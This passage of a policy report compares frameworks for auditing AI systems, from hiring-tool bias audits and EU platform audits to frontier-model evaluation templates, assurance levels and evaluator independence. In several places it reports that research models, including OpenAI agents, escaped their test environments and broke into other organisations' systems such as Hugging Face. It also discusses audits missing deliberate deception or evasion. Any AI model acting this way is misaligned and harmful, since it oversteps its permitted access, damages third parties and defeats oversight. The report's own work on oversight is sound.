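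The developer then documents the measures that reduce each risk. Depending on the measure, the evidence can be ordinary documentation, a test report, a description of a process, or some combination of these. A test report must describe the set-up and the test data as well as the results. Every criterion has a code so readers can follow the argument from a risk to the evidence. For example, FN-R-CD-CR-01 is the first criterion for fairness risks that arise when conditions change.

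If the system misses a criterion, or meets it only some of the time, the overall assessment must record a discrepancy. The system does not automatically fail, because the assessor may accept the gap if it is reasonably small and the developer can show that closing it would cause worse problems elsewhere, such as when a fairness criterion conflicts with accuracy. This is an advantage over capAI's protocol because the developer cannot simply declare a risk addressed when the criterion is already written down and any shortfall must be recorded beside it.

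Anyone relying on an assessment needs to know when it took place and who ran the tests, because both can affect how much a favourable result shows. The catalogue allows an assessment before a system goes into use. The assessor then mainly judges whether the planned monitoring would be good enough, without knowing whether the company will carry it out. Assessors may also rely on the developer's test results instead of running their own, although Poretschkin and colleagues say that independent tests give more assurance.

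### Reports that allow a repeat audit

Recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media, are harder to audit against a fixed criterion because the possible harms are diffuse and the platforms change constantly. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) proposes a method designed with the EU's law on large online platforms in mind. Auditors first study the platform and decide whom to involve. They then define risk scenarios, take measurements, evaluate the results and write a report.

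A scenario makes a vague risk testable by specifying a person, a harm, a part of the platform and a wider effect. In one example, a young adult in a personal crisis sees too many videos about self-harm in TikTok's "For You" feed, which might worsen a general mental health crisis among young adults.

Auditors can measure the risk that a platform harms young adults' mental health in several ways, each of which captures only part of it. They could collect search results for self-harm terms over 30 days, which would show how much of this material exists but not whether the platform promotes it. They could create fake accounts for users aged 18 to 25, have each scroll for an hour a day, and see how quickly the feed adapts to an interest in depression. This tests the recommender but provides little evidence of harm to real people. A survey of 1,000 regular users would measure harm more directly,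 but the relevant young adults are hard to reach. Meßmer and Degeling want auditors to rank the options by how much they can detect and how difficult they are to carry out, and to explain the choice in the report.

The report should also let someone else repeat the audit. Its appendix can contain the survey questions, additional results, and references to the code or raw data. One reason to repeat an audit is to check whether the platform's repairs worked. In an example from Meßmer and Degeling, the first auditors count self-harm videos by their hashtags, and the platform then bans those hashtags. Repeating the count would show a fall even if users had moved to new hashtags. A second auditor who also has the original scenario can recognise that the harm may have continued and measure it another way.

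An audit may be impossible to repeat exactly, because the same measurement can give a different result once the platform's content or algorithm has changed. Meßmer and Degeling therefore ask for a description of the platform at the time of the audit, so that later results are at least comparable.

*AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) suggests collecting evidence continuously. It distinguishes static artefacts, such as a record of design decisions, from dynamic ones, such as logs that a system generates during training and use. In one of its two industrial projects, software extracted information from environmental permits for a federal agency. One audit question was how the software's average confidence changed over time for each type of information. Similar logs from a hiring tool could show when its selection rates shifted and which version was running at the time.

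However, logs rarely record why a company made a change, so companies would still need to keep a written change record. Waltersdorfer and colleagues also accept that tracking everything is seldom feasible and can create privacy problems. Someone has to decide in advance which traces to keep, and an auditor cannot recover the rest later.

### Public or restricted release

A company could follow the internal audit framework, capAI or the Fraunhofer catalogue closely and still disclose almost nothing to the public. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) draws on a survey and interviews with people in the field, and recommends compulsory disclosure of the key components of audit findings for peer review.

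They also recommend requiring independent audits against clear standards, notifying people when an algorithm is involved in decisions about them, reporting real-world harm, giving the people most at risk a direct role, and evaluating auditors, possibly with accreditation. Notice would make disclosure more useful, because a rejected job applicant who does not know that software screened her has no reason to look for an audit of it.

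Their argument for disclosure rests partly on two sellers of hiring software. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting its audit while keeping the report behind a non-disclosure agreement. Pymetrics published the full method and results of its audit, but researchers objected that it marketed the audit as "third-party" when it had paid for the audit and its employees had co-written it. Publishing the audit gave critics the material to challenge it but did not make it independent. Costanza-Chock and colleagues call auditors "third-party" only if they have no contract with the company, so they would count both audits as second-party.

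*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proposes a registry that would hold a report from every audit. It would offer summaries either to everyone or to people whose requests had been vetted. Even if few people read it, the registry would prevent a company that commissioned three audits from publishing the flattering one and concealing the others, provided that the duty to register covered all three.

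The proposals differ a good deal in which documents they cover. A dash in this table means the proposal's disclosure recommendation does not mention that document.

| Proposal | Description of the data | Test results | Mitigation plan | Change record | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit framework, Raji and colleagues | Datasheet | Adversarial tests and a ranked risk chart | Plan by auditors and engineers | Design history file, with no separate retest report | Company leaders and product team |
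| capAI, Floridi and colleagues | Internal list and checks; brief public note on sources and consent | Internal protocol only | Short internal accounts of how staff dealt with risks | Internal documentation of model changes; public review dates | Company staff, with a database entry and an optional public scorecard |
| Fraunhofer catalogue, Poretschkin and colleagues | Documentation of data-related measures | Reports with set-up and test data | Measures matched to criteria, with gaps recorded | Processes for monitoring a system in use | Developers and assessors |
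| Risk-scenario method, Meßmer and Degeling | References to raw data in an appendix | Findings for each scenario, with methods | Measures that the auditor recommends | Repeat audits to check repairs | Varies with the type of audit |
| *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock and colleagues | – | Key components of the findings | – | – | Peer reviewers |
| Audit registry, Raji, Xu and colleagues | – | Summary of the results | – | Repeated assessments, including after release | The public or vetted applicants |

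Inioluwa Deborah Raji co-wrote the internal audit framework and both of the 2022 papers, and *Outsider Oversight* accepts that internal audits are valuable but rejects relying on them alone. The proposals differ mostly on how far to trust a company to handle unfavorable findings about itself.

One reason to restrict release is that revealing a model's technical settings can help attackers, as Poretschkin and colleagues point out. Floridi and colleagues designed their scorecard to contain nothing competitive or sensitive. Raji, Xu and colleagues also raise cost, citing a study that found listed companies spent an average of $2.2 million complying with US financial reporting rules, and a small hiring-software firm would struggle to pay a similar amount. They also describe research on restaurant hygiene grades in ten jurisdictions, which found that grades were inflated and inconsistent and that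 inspectors were diverted from more serious hazards. An AI audit that ended in a single public grade might have the same problems.

Confidentiality protects poor auditors as well as trade secrets. Raji, Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of audits in which the accounting firm PwC missed major violations. Because the audits were confidential, other researchers and campaign groups could not check them. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that audits by researchers and civil society are vital to oversight, but these groups often have little to work with beyond what companies release. In Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased. Could auditors lend a hand?*, Costanza-Chock said that the lack of disclosure makes it extremely difficult to tell whether audits are improving accountability.

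The evidence that publication changes companies' behaviour is weaker. Raji, Xu and colleagues found one study in which food businesses complied better once inspectors had to disclose their results, and others in which similar schemes had no effect. Nearly all of their evidence comes from outside AI. The registry seems easier to justify as a defence against selective reporting, because that benefit does not depend on how companies react to publicity.

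Raji, Xu and colleagues compared 13 audit schemes in other industries, from nursing homes to children's toys. All of them gave auditors some access to confidential information, but only four required any public disclosure of the audit's contents.

Deciding how much a summary should contain is harder. A peer reviewer needs the method and the counts, and someone repeating the audit may also need code and data. Raji, Xu and colleagues do not specify what the registry's summaries would include or who would judge requests for access. If only academics and regulators qualified for access, the registry would do little for a rejected applicant or a journalist.

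One model they cite would give companies time to fix defects before they are made public. When the US body that oversees financial auditors finds defects at an audit firm, it does not publish those that the firm fixes within 12 months. A similar rule for hiring tools would give the vendor a strong reason to act quickly, but applicants whom a faulty tool had rejected before the repair might never learn that they had grounds for complaint.

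## What framework authors propose for audits of the most capable models

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can write software, explain virology and work for hours on their own, so an audit can test only a small part of what they do. The results also depend on which version the auditor tested, for how long, and with which safeguards switched on. Proposals for auditing these models therefore concentrate on making auditors report their test conditions.

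### The audit card

*Audit Cards*, by Leon Staufer, Mick Yang and two co-authors, proposes a checklist for what auditors should disclose. Auditors can publish their answers separately or add them to a system card. Three principles apply to every answer. Auditors should justify their choices, such as why a virology quiz is a fair test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon. They should state their assumptions, such as what kind of attacker they have in mind, and the limitations of their evidence, so that nobody takes it to prove more than it does.

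The questions themselves fall under six headings:

| Heading | What the auditor reports |
|---|---|
| Who | The auditors' expertise and background, in anonymous form if necessary |
| What | The version and components tested, any exclusions, the risk in question, and what would make the finding out of date |
| How | The design of the tests and how to interpret the scores |
| Access | Which parts of the system and which documents the auditors could examine, and how much time, staff and computing power they had |
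| Integrity | Who chose and paid the auditors, their conflicts of interest, and contract terms such as non-disclosure agreements |
| Review | Who checked the work, how readers can report errors, and what the public version omits |

The outside investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face shows why these details matter. A card for it would list the short visit and the lack of access to the main model under "access", the pre-agreed questions under "what", and OpenAI's power to redact under "review". Readers could use those entries to judge how far to trust a reassuring finding, and the entries would not reveal any trade secrets.

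Staufer and his co-authors drew the template from earlier literature. They found only eight relevant papers on AI audits, evaluations and reporting, so they added work from neighbouring fields until they had 25. They began with 24 items that a report might cover and scored each paper on each item, giving 2 if the item was a central argument, 1 if it was a minor one and 0 if it was not mentioned. After four rounds of revision and some advice from experts, they grouped the items under the principles and headings above.

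The literature supports some parts of the template more than others. In the published scores, assumptions are a central argument in 23 of the 25 papers, but only 12 papers mention the auditors' access and only 11 mention integrity. The choice of papers also involved some judgement, and Anka Reuel and Stephen Casper, who co-wrote *Audit Cards*, each led one of the papers in the sample. There is still good reason to ask about access, because only two of the 21 laws, company policies and other governance documents that Staufer and colleagues examined required or recommended reporting it.

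### The report and its level of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a structure for the whole audit report, whereas an audit card gives the context of an audit. The report starts with the audit's scope and how much assurance it provides. The auditor then gives conclusions, with any reservations, and explains the reasoning behind each conclusion. After that, the auditor recommends ways to fix problems and provides as much detailed documentation as confidentiality and the secrecy of the tests allow.

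Many of the people behind this proposal would benefit if companies adopted it. Miles Brundage runs an institute devoted to AI verification and evaluation, and his co-authors include staff from three evaluation organisations (METR, Apollo Research and Transluce), an AI insurance company and the testing firm UL Solutions. The paper says that co-authors do not necessarily endorse all of it. None of them lists a frontier developer as an affiliation, so the proposal mostly reflects what auditors want to see rather than what companies have agreed to show them.

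The assurance statement uses a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Length and access | Rough cost | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the company's documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
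| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the system's internals, many internal documents, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Sloppy safety practices; test results that the company has cherry-picked | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
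| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, checks on hardware | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them and would typically conclude, "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". That would be true whether the system lacked the ability or the auditor failed to bring it out in three weeks. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns some of the company's own tests and checks that the company followed its release procedure. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties, and Brundage and colleagues think governments might need it to check an agreement between the US and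 China.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of the year, and the two higher levels might follow in 2027 if someone invested heavily in the technology. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

Customers could easily misread the scale, because the level shows how confident the auditor is in the findings, whether good or bad. An AAL-3 audit could in principle establish that a company's safeguards are terrible, so a company that advertises "an AAL-3 audit" has not told customers what the auditor found. Brundage and colleagues also concede that some other industries would not consider an engagement at AAL-1, the minimum level, to be an audit.

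The level also covers only what the auditor examined. A developer usually has many models, including research versions, cheaper variants and versions for particular customers. An auditor could correctly conclude that the best-known product is well controlled while a riskier internal model goes unexamined. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness" and therefore want the scope and the level printed together.

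The public summary would cover only the scope, level and conclusions, while some government bodies and employees below the executives could get a lightly redacted version of the full report. The auditor would attest that the summary is fair, which makes it harder for a company to quote only the favorable part of a damning report. However, this safeguard depends on the auditor's willingness to contradict a client, and the summary does not have to include the reasoning or recommendations. Brundage and colleagues would send disputes over redaction to arbitration until a standard-setting body exists to handle them.

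### When findings expire

The audit card is meant to specify which changes would make an evaluation obsolete and how long it should stay relevant without an update. The changes could include substantial further training, a new component, a new use for the system or discoveries about similar systems. For example, if researchers find a new way around the safeguards on one company's model, an earlier reassuring finding about a rival's model may no longer hold, even if that model hasn't changed. None of the 20 published reports that Staufer and colleagues scored included such criteria.

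Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically, whereas the audit card leaves readers to work out whether a finding has expired. Each certification would list the model version, safety settings and deployment method it assumes, and define what counts as a material change. After such a change, the certification would be flagged or downgraded until the auditor had reviewed it. Certifications could also expire after a set period.

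Suppose an auditor finds that a model refuses to help make a dangerous virus as long as its filters are on. The company later relaxes one filter for a group of customers because it keeps blocking legitimate biologists. An audit that described only the model would still appear valid, since the model's name and version number are the same, but the finding would no longer cover those customers.

Different parts of a company also change at different speeds. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining aspects that change slowly, such as safety culture, once or twice a year and reviewing the audit after each major release or serious incident. They would leave the rest, such as filter settings, to automated monitoring.

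Changes are hard to notice because outsiders cannot see most filter settings, so the auditor needs either monitoring software or a company that reports its own changes. An AAL-1 audit has little monitoring, and Brundage and colleagues expect its conclusions to become outdated soonest. They also acknowledge that nobody has agreed how big a change must be before it matters, so a company could describe an inconvenient change as minor. A fixed expiry date is cruder, since a finding may lapse too early or too late, but anyone can check whether the date has passed.

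### A standard for chemical and biological tests

The general templates leave most of the technical detail to the auditor. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists exactly what a developer should publish about benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It applies to the developer's own report on a new model. Four of its eight authors work for METR or SecureBio, which evaluate models, and 23 experts, some of them from frontier AI companies, advised on it.

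STREAM has 28 criteria in the form of questions. Some are alternatives, such as separate questions for human and automated graders, so only 22 or 23 apply to a typical test. The first questions cover the threat the test is about and the result that would rule a dangerous ability in or out. A developer that reports a score of 60% without saying what score would have been alarming fails this part. Other questions cover the number of items, the grading, the exact model version, the techniques testers used to get the best performance out of the model, the uncertainty in the score, and how human experts did on the same test.

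The last group of questions is the most unusual. The developer should say what evidence would disprove its conclusions and whether it decided this in advance. It should also report any notable disagreements about what the results mean, and how long people had to interpret them before the model's release. If staff had two days, readers would rightly trust the interpretation less, and the company would probably be embarrassed to disclose it.

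For its report on the o3 model, OpenAI used a published test about laboratory protocols but replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. The change was reasonable, but outsiders need a good description of the new version to make sense of the score. Another problem is that developers can make a model look safer by publishing only results with the safeguards on. Those results reveal little about what the model can do if someone later finds a way around the safeguards.

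Some of the details that STREAM requests could help an attacker. The developer can leave these out of the public report, show them to an independent third party such as a government AI security institute, and print a statement from that body. This resembles the attested summary that Brundage and colleagues propose, but it is more informative because the third party vouches for specific missing details, so readers know what is missing and who has seen it.

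STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a developer could run a poor test, describe it perfectly and meet every criterion. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this, but a full description at least lets other biologists point out that the test is poor.

### Independence and AEF-1

AEF-1 is a standard for evaluators' independence and terms of work, published with a checklist by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI systems. It requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, and the developer must not have had organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues also cite its rules that payment must not depend on the findings and that evaluators should be free to choose their own methods. They want watchdogs to check whether published assessments meet the standard, including whether the assessments disclose limits on access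 and publication. METR, Transluce and SecureBio are early adopters, according to the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories.

AEF-1 is a standard written by evaluators for evaluators, which is an obvious weakness. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that it is full of loopholes and that the Forum's members are closely tied to the AI industry through donors and former jobs. Its checklist asks whether anyone on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor, so someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals generally look further back. PNAS, for example, asks about the previous 48 months.

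This came up in November 2026, when METR published an assessment of Anthropic. One of METR's evaluators had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's own report. Readers could therefore find out about them, but only because METR was candid beyond what the checklist question required.

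Bak-Coleman also objects that the rule on control applies only to the developer under evaluation, so a rival could control the evaluator without breaking the rule. OpenAI has chosen Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of its assessors, and Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. Under AEF-1, Goodfire would have to disclose that stake if Anthropic still holds it. The example illustrates the gap in the rule but does not show a breach of independence, because nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

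AEF-1 has a general clause requiring evaluators to clearly disclose "potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". A fair-minded evaluator would read that as covering a job offer. The loopholes matter most for evaluators who will answer only the specific questions.

### How much access, and what it proves

Developers and evaluators disagree most about access. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, set out its position in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The paper describes practices that member companies use or have considered, and says these are not prescribed standards. It divides outside assessments by purpose. Some confirm the developer's work by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods or checking whether its conclusions follow from its evidence. Others test the model with the assessor's own methods, or attack its safeguards as a malicious user would.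 Outside experts may also add knowledge the developer lacks, which is useful but closer to consulting than auditing.

The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to get "only the minimum information necessary", with protection for training data and model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). It also wants the developer to choose when and how deeply to involve them. This position is largely unsurprising, since the Forum represents the companies being assessed. A month later, in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Forum urged the US standards agency to draw on practices like those in the Forum's own reports. If the agency did so, a description of what companies already do could become the basis for judging them.

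The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks for much more. Evaluators would work inside the company with access equivalent to that of its "own highly privileged employees", except to customers' data and similar material. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model shortly before release, but the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so no test of the final version could have caught it. Apollo Research has a stake in this because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but its argument about timing is still right.

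*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that outside evaluators often get too little information and time. It notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Voluntary promises can leave just as much room for interpretation. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. In November the company signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a generally friendly commentary, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements fall short of the pledge.

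Better access would not guarantee useful results, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how anyone can ensure them. An evaluator with the same access as an employee can still run a bad test. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a biological weapons test that might measure only general knowledge of microbiology, a flaw that more access would not correct. Even a good test does not inform the public if a contract keeps its results private.

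In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for disclosing that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems, but points out that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. Embedding a few evaluators inside the companies would let those evaluators verify it. Everyone else would have to trust the evaluators instead of the companies, which is an improvement only if the evaluators are independent and can publish what they find.

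The AI Evaluator Forum's letter combines access with a right to publish. Companies could redact findings only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. They would also have to protect evaluators from retaliation for unflattering conclusions and let them speak directly to the board. Brundage and colleagues add a rule from financial auditing: if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference. Without this rule, a company with something to hide would do better to deny access and accept an exclusion in the report.

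### Rigid and flexible templates

Brundage and colleagues see dangers in both rigid and flexible standards. If the rules are too rigid, auditors follow a checklist and miss the real risks, and developers optimise for whatever the checklist measures. Rules also take years to update, while models change within months. If the rules are too flexible, companies can choose a lenient auditor, and auditors can be less thorough. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues propose fixing the goals and letting the methods change.

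Most of the other authors tend to favour flexibility. In its outline for a standard on AI testing, NIST says it does not expect to recommend specific methods, because the field is changing so fast. It plans a general framework to help organisations design their own approach. Staufer and colleagues call the audit card a flexible guide whose questions will not all apply to every evaluation, though they also think future rules would benefit from more specific templates. STREAM is the most rigid of these proposals, but it allows for change by covering a single field and carrying a version number.

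The case for flexibility is much stronger for methods than for reporting. A rule that auditors must use a particular biology test would be obsolete once models could pass it easily, and developers might train for it in the meantime. A rule that auditors must report the model version, the number of days they had and who could edit the report would not become obsolete in this way, and it would be difficult to game without lying. The AEF-1 checklist shows that even reporting rules can be too narrow, but a broader question would fix that. An evaluator asked to list every job, contract and offer involving an AI company in the past four years would find it hard to give an evasive answer.

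### Mitigation plans and change records

Proposals for auditing decision-making systems, such as the internal audit framework of Raji and colleagues, usually included a plan for reducing the risks that the auditors found. Proposals for frontier models give such plans much less attention. A dash in this table means that the proposal does not ask for anything of the kind.

| Proposal | Written mainly by | Description of the data | Test results | Mitigation plan | Change record |
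|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit card, Staufer and colleagues | Academic researchers | Whether auditors saw the training data | Methods and how to interpret scores | – | Changes that would make the finding obsolete |
| Audit report, Brundage and colleagues | Evaluators and policy researchers | Auditors see some training data from AAL-2 upwards | Conclusions, reasoning and evidence | The auditor's recommendations | Conditions under which findings lapse |
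| STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues | Evaluators and policy researchers | Number and type of test questions, with an example | Scores, uncertainty and human comparison | Safeguards active during the test | Exact version tested |
| Open letter, AI Evaluator Forum | Evaluators | – | Public release of findings and evidence | – | – |
| *Third-Party Assessments*, Frontier Model Forum | Frontier developers | – | Full results, with limitations | Tests of whether safeguards work; recommendations | – |

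The imbalance is clearest in STREAM, where only one of the 28 criteria mentions safety mitigations, and it covers only which ones were active during the test. Staufer and colleagues built the audit card from 24 items, none of which concerns what the company did about the findings. They note in an appendix that other experts want evaluations reported alongside the developer's efforts to reduce each risk, and that the audit card leaves this out.

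The Frontier Model Forum wants outsiders to test whether safeguards work, and Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine safeguards at every level. But testing existing safeguards does not produce a plan that assigns each new finding a measure, an owner and a deadline. Brundage and colleagues come closest to such a plan because their audit report has a section for recommendations, but it has no matching section for the company's response. The report would record the company's objections where appropriate, which covers the recommendations the company disputes but not the ones it accepts and then does not carry out.

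Change records have a similar gap. The rules on expiry require someone to track changes that might make a good finding false, but they do not require anyone to show that a repair has made a bad finding obsolete. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to have a chance to fix problems before the results are published. This is good for safety, but the report could then describe the repaired system without mentioning the fault, and other developers with the same fault would learn nothing from it.

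These frameworks also include little description of the data, and none has a real equivalent of the datasheet proposed by Gebru and colleagues. The audit card records whether auditors could see the training data, STREAM describes the test questions, and the Frontier Model Forum treats training data as property to protect.

In fairness, most of these documents aim to improve how evaluations are reported, and Staufer and colleagues offer the audit card as one tool among several. The Frontier Model Forum has a separate report on mitigations. Authorship probably matters too. Raji and colleagues wrote for auditors inside a company, who could agree on repairs with the engineers. Outside evaluators can recommend changes but cannot set deadlines for someone else's staff, and perhaps for that reason their templates cover only the evaluators' own work.

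Under the current proposals, a company could receive ten recommendations, act on two, and publish a summary that omits both numbers, and its auditor could still truthfully attest that the summary is fair. This would be easy to correct. A public summary could state how many recommendations the auditor made, how many the company accepted, and which version contains each repair that the auditor has retested. The counts would not help an attacker.

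## What laws require auditors and companies to write down and publish

The templates described so far are voluntary, but lawmakers have made some of the same documents compulsory. The most detailed rules come from the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which is only partly about AI. It regulates online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines, and requires audits of those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Most of these large services use algorithms to choose what each user sees.

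### The EU's audits of large platforms

Every year, each of these platforms must pay an independent organisation to check whether it has met its obligations under the Act, which include assessing and reducing the risks its service poses to society. Under Article 37, as copied in *Independent audit* by the compliance firm Prighter, the auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for the next 12. The fee cannot depend on the result. The AEF-1 checklist for frontier evaluators covers a shorter period, since it includes only simultaneous employment.

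The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the working rules. Before the audit starts, the platform must describe its internal controls, hand over the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and explain its data sources and algorithms. The auditor also gets access to the data it needs, including personal data, and to test environments, staff and premises. Nobody has to describe each dataset in a standard form, as a datasheet would. The closest requirement is that the auditor justify in the final report the size of any sample and the way it was chosen. The platform may not interfere with that choice.

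The audit report follows a fixed template, which the European Commission introduced partly to make reports comparable. It lists the members of the audit team, any outside parties the auditor consulted, and what each contributed. It also includes a declaration of interests and, in an annex, the contract between the auditor and the platform. An audit card would contain much of the same information, but a frontier evaluator can decline to fill one in.

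The auditor must describe the tests it planned before starting work and any later changes to the plan. If an auditor drops a test that is going badly for the client, the report should show it. Medical researchers register their trials in advance for a similar reason.

The results of any tests go in another annex. Auditors always have to test the platform's internal controls, for example whether staff actually assess the risks of a new feature before launch. They have to test the algorithms only if they have reasonable doubts about compliance or consider such tests necessary. Otherwise they can use "substantive analytical procedures", which means inferring compliance from information they have assessed. A favourable conclusion about a recommender system could therefore rest on documents and interviews alone, and readers would have to check the annex to see whether the auditors had tested the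 system.

### Opinions and replies

The auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on the platform's compliance with each obligation. These separate conclusions are much more informative than the overall opinion, which follows from them by a fixed rule. If any conclusion is negative, the overall opinion is negative, so a platform that failed one obligation out of 40 gets the same overall opinion as one that failed 30.

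Auditors can reach a conclusion with a "reasonable level of assurance", which the regulation defines as high but not absolute. An auditor that cannot reach that level must explain why. If the platform refused access to something important, the explanation should reveal it.

The audit criteria are a weaker point, because the auditor has to base them on the platform's own benchmarks. Suppose a video platform decides that it protects minors adequately if less than 5% of the videos it recommends to them are harmful, and it meets that target. An auditor might consider 5% far too high. But according to the European Commission's explanatory recitals, an auditor that finds a platform meets its own benchmarks but has remarks about them should conclude "positive with comments", so the platform still passes, with the objection noted in the report.

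The rules handle temporary failures better. If a platform broke a rule for three months and complied for the other nine, the auditor must record the breach and should comment on any plans the platform has shared to correct it.

If the overall opinion is not simply positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe for each. The platform then has one month to adopt an audit implementation report setting out what it will do. If it rejects a recommendation, it must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures it has taken. X (2025), for instance, answered an audit report of 1 September 2025 with an implementation report dated the same month. The frontier proposals do not include this kind of reply.

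A month is too short for most repairs, so an implementation report is closer to a mitigation plan than to a change record. The platform does not have to say later which version of its software contains a repair, or whether anyone retested it. The next audit partly fills this gap. It begins where the previous one ended, and the auditor must check whether the platform met its duties relating to the earlier audit, including the duty to take due account of the recommendations. The auditor must also compare how the platform dealt with each systemic risk before and after it introduced measures against that risk. These checks could produce good evidence about repairs, but it would arrive up to a year later and might be spread over a long report.

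### What platforms may remove

The platform sends the complete reports to the European Commission and to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator in the country where the platform is based. Article 42, reproduced in Prighter's *Transparency reporting obligations*, gives the platform three months from receiving the audit report to publish that report, the implementation report, the results of its own risk assessment and its mitigation measures. If an auditor delivered a negative report on 1 September, the platform would have to adopt its implementation report by 1 October and publish both reports by 1 December.

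The platform may remove information from the public versions if it is confidential or if publishing it would seriously weaken the service's security, undermine public security, or harm users. It must then explain the removals to the regulators.

The European Commission interprets this exception strictly in its answers to questions about the reports. It says platforms should redact only in exceptional cases, justify each redaction separately, and black out the text so that the public can see how much is missing. They cannot claim confidentiality for a whole risk assessment. Information counts as confidential only if few people know it, disclosing it is likely to cause serious harm, and the interest that would be harmed deserves protection when weighed against the public's interest in knowing. A finding that merely embarrassed the platform would probably fail that test. OpenAI, by contrast,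 could remove any non-public information from the outside report on the Hugging Face break-in.

Published answers are not legislation, and a court could read the exception more broadly. However, the Commission warns that it may treat unjustified redactions as an infringement of the Act. Under its approach, the public can see where text has been redacted, but only regulators receive the reasons.

### New York City's summary for hiring tools

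New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, is much narrower than the DSA and makes audit figures public. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary on its website and keep it there for at least six months after last using the tool.

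The summary must state the date of the audit, the date the employer began using the tool, and the source of the data, with an explanation. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, it gives the number of applicants, their selection rate and the impact ratio. It also gives the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The city does not allow auditors to guess the missing information from names or other clues, so the unknown group can be large. As the earlier worked example showed, readers cannot tell from the group's size alone how far the true ratio might be from the published one.

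The data source listed in the summary may be other companies' applicants, because a vendor can commission one audit that pools data from many employers. An employer may rely on that audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. If there is too little real data for a meaningful audit, the auditor can use test data, and the summary must include the reason for using it and where it came from.

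Many tools score applicants instead of selecting or rejecting them. For these tools, the city replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This can hide a gap at the top of the ranking. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The published ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, and 60 of them are men and 40 are women, the ratio for interviews is 0.67, but the employer does not have to publish that figure.

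Almost nothing can be left out of the required summary. The auditor may omit the impact ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must justify the omission and still give the group's size and selection rate. No trade-secret exception applies to the required figures. A city can insist on this more easily when the figures fit into a small table and reveal nothing about how the tool works.

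Local Law 144 does not require a mitigation plan or a record of changes, and it sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool without violating this law, although other discrimination laws may still apply. If the next year's audit shows a better ratio, no one has to disclose whether the tool changed or only the applicants did. Employers also do not have to send the audit to the city. Penalties are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one.

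### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

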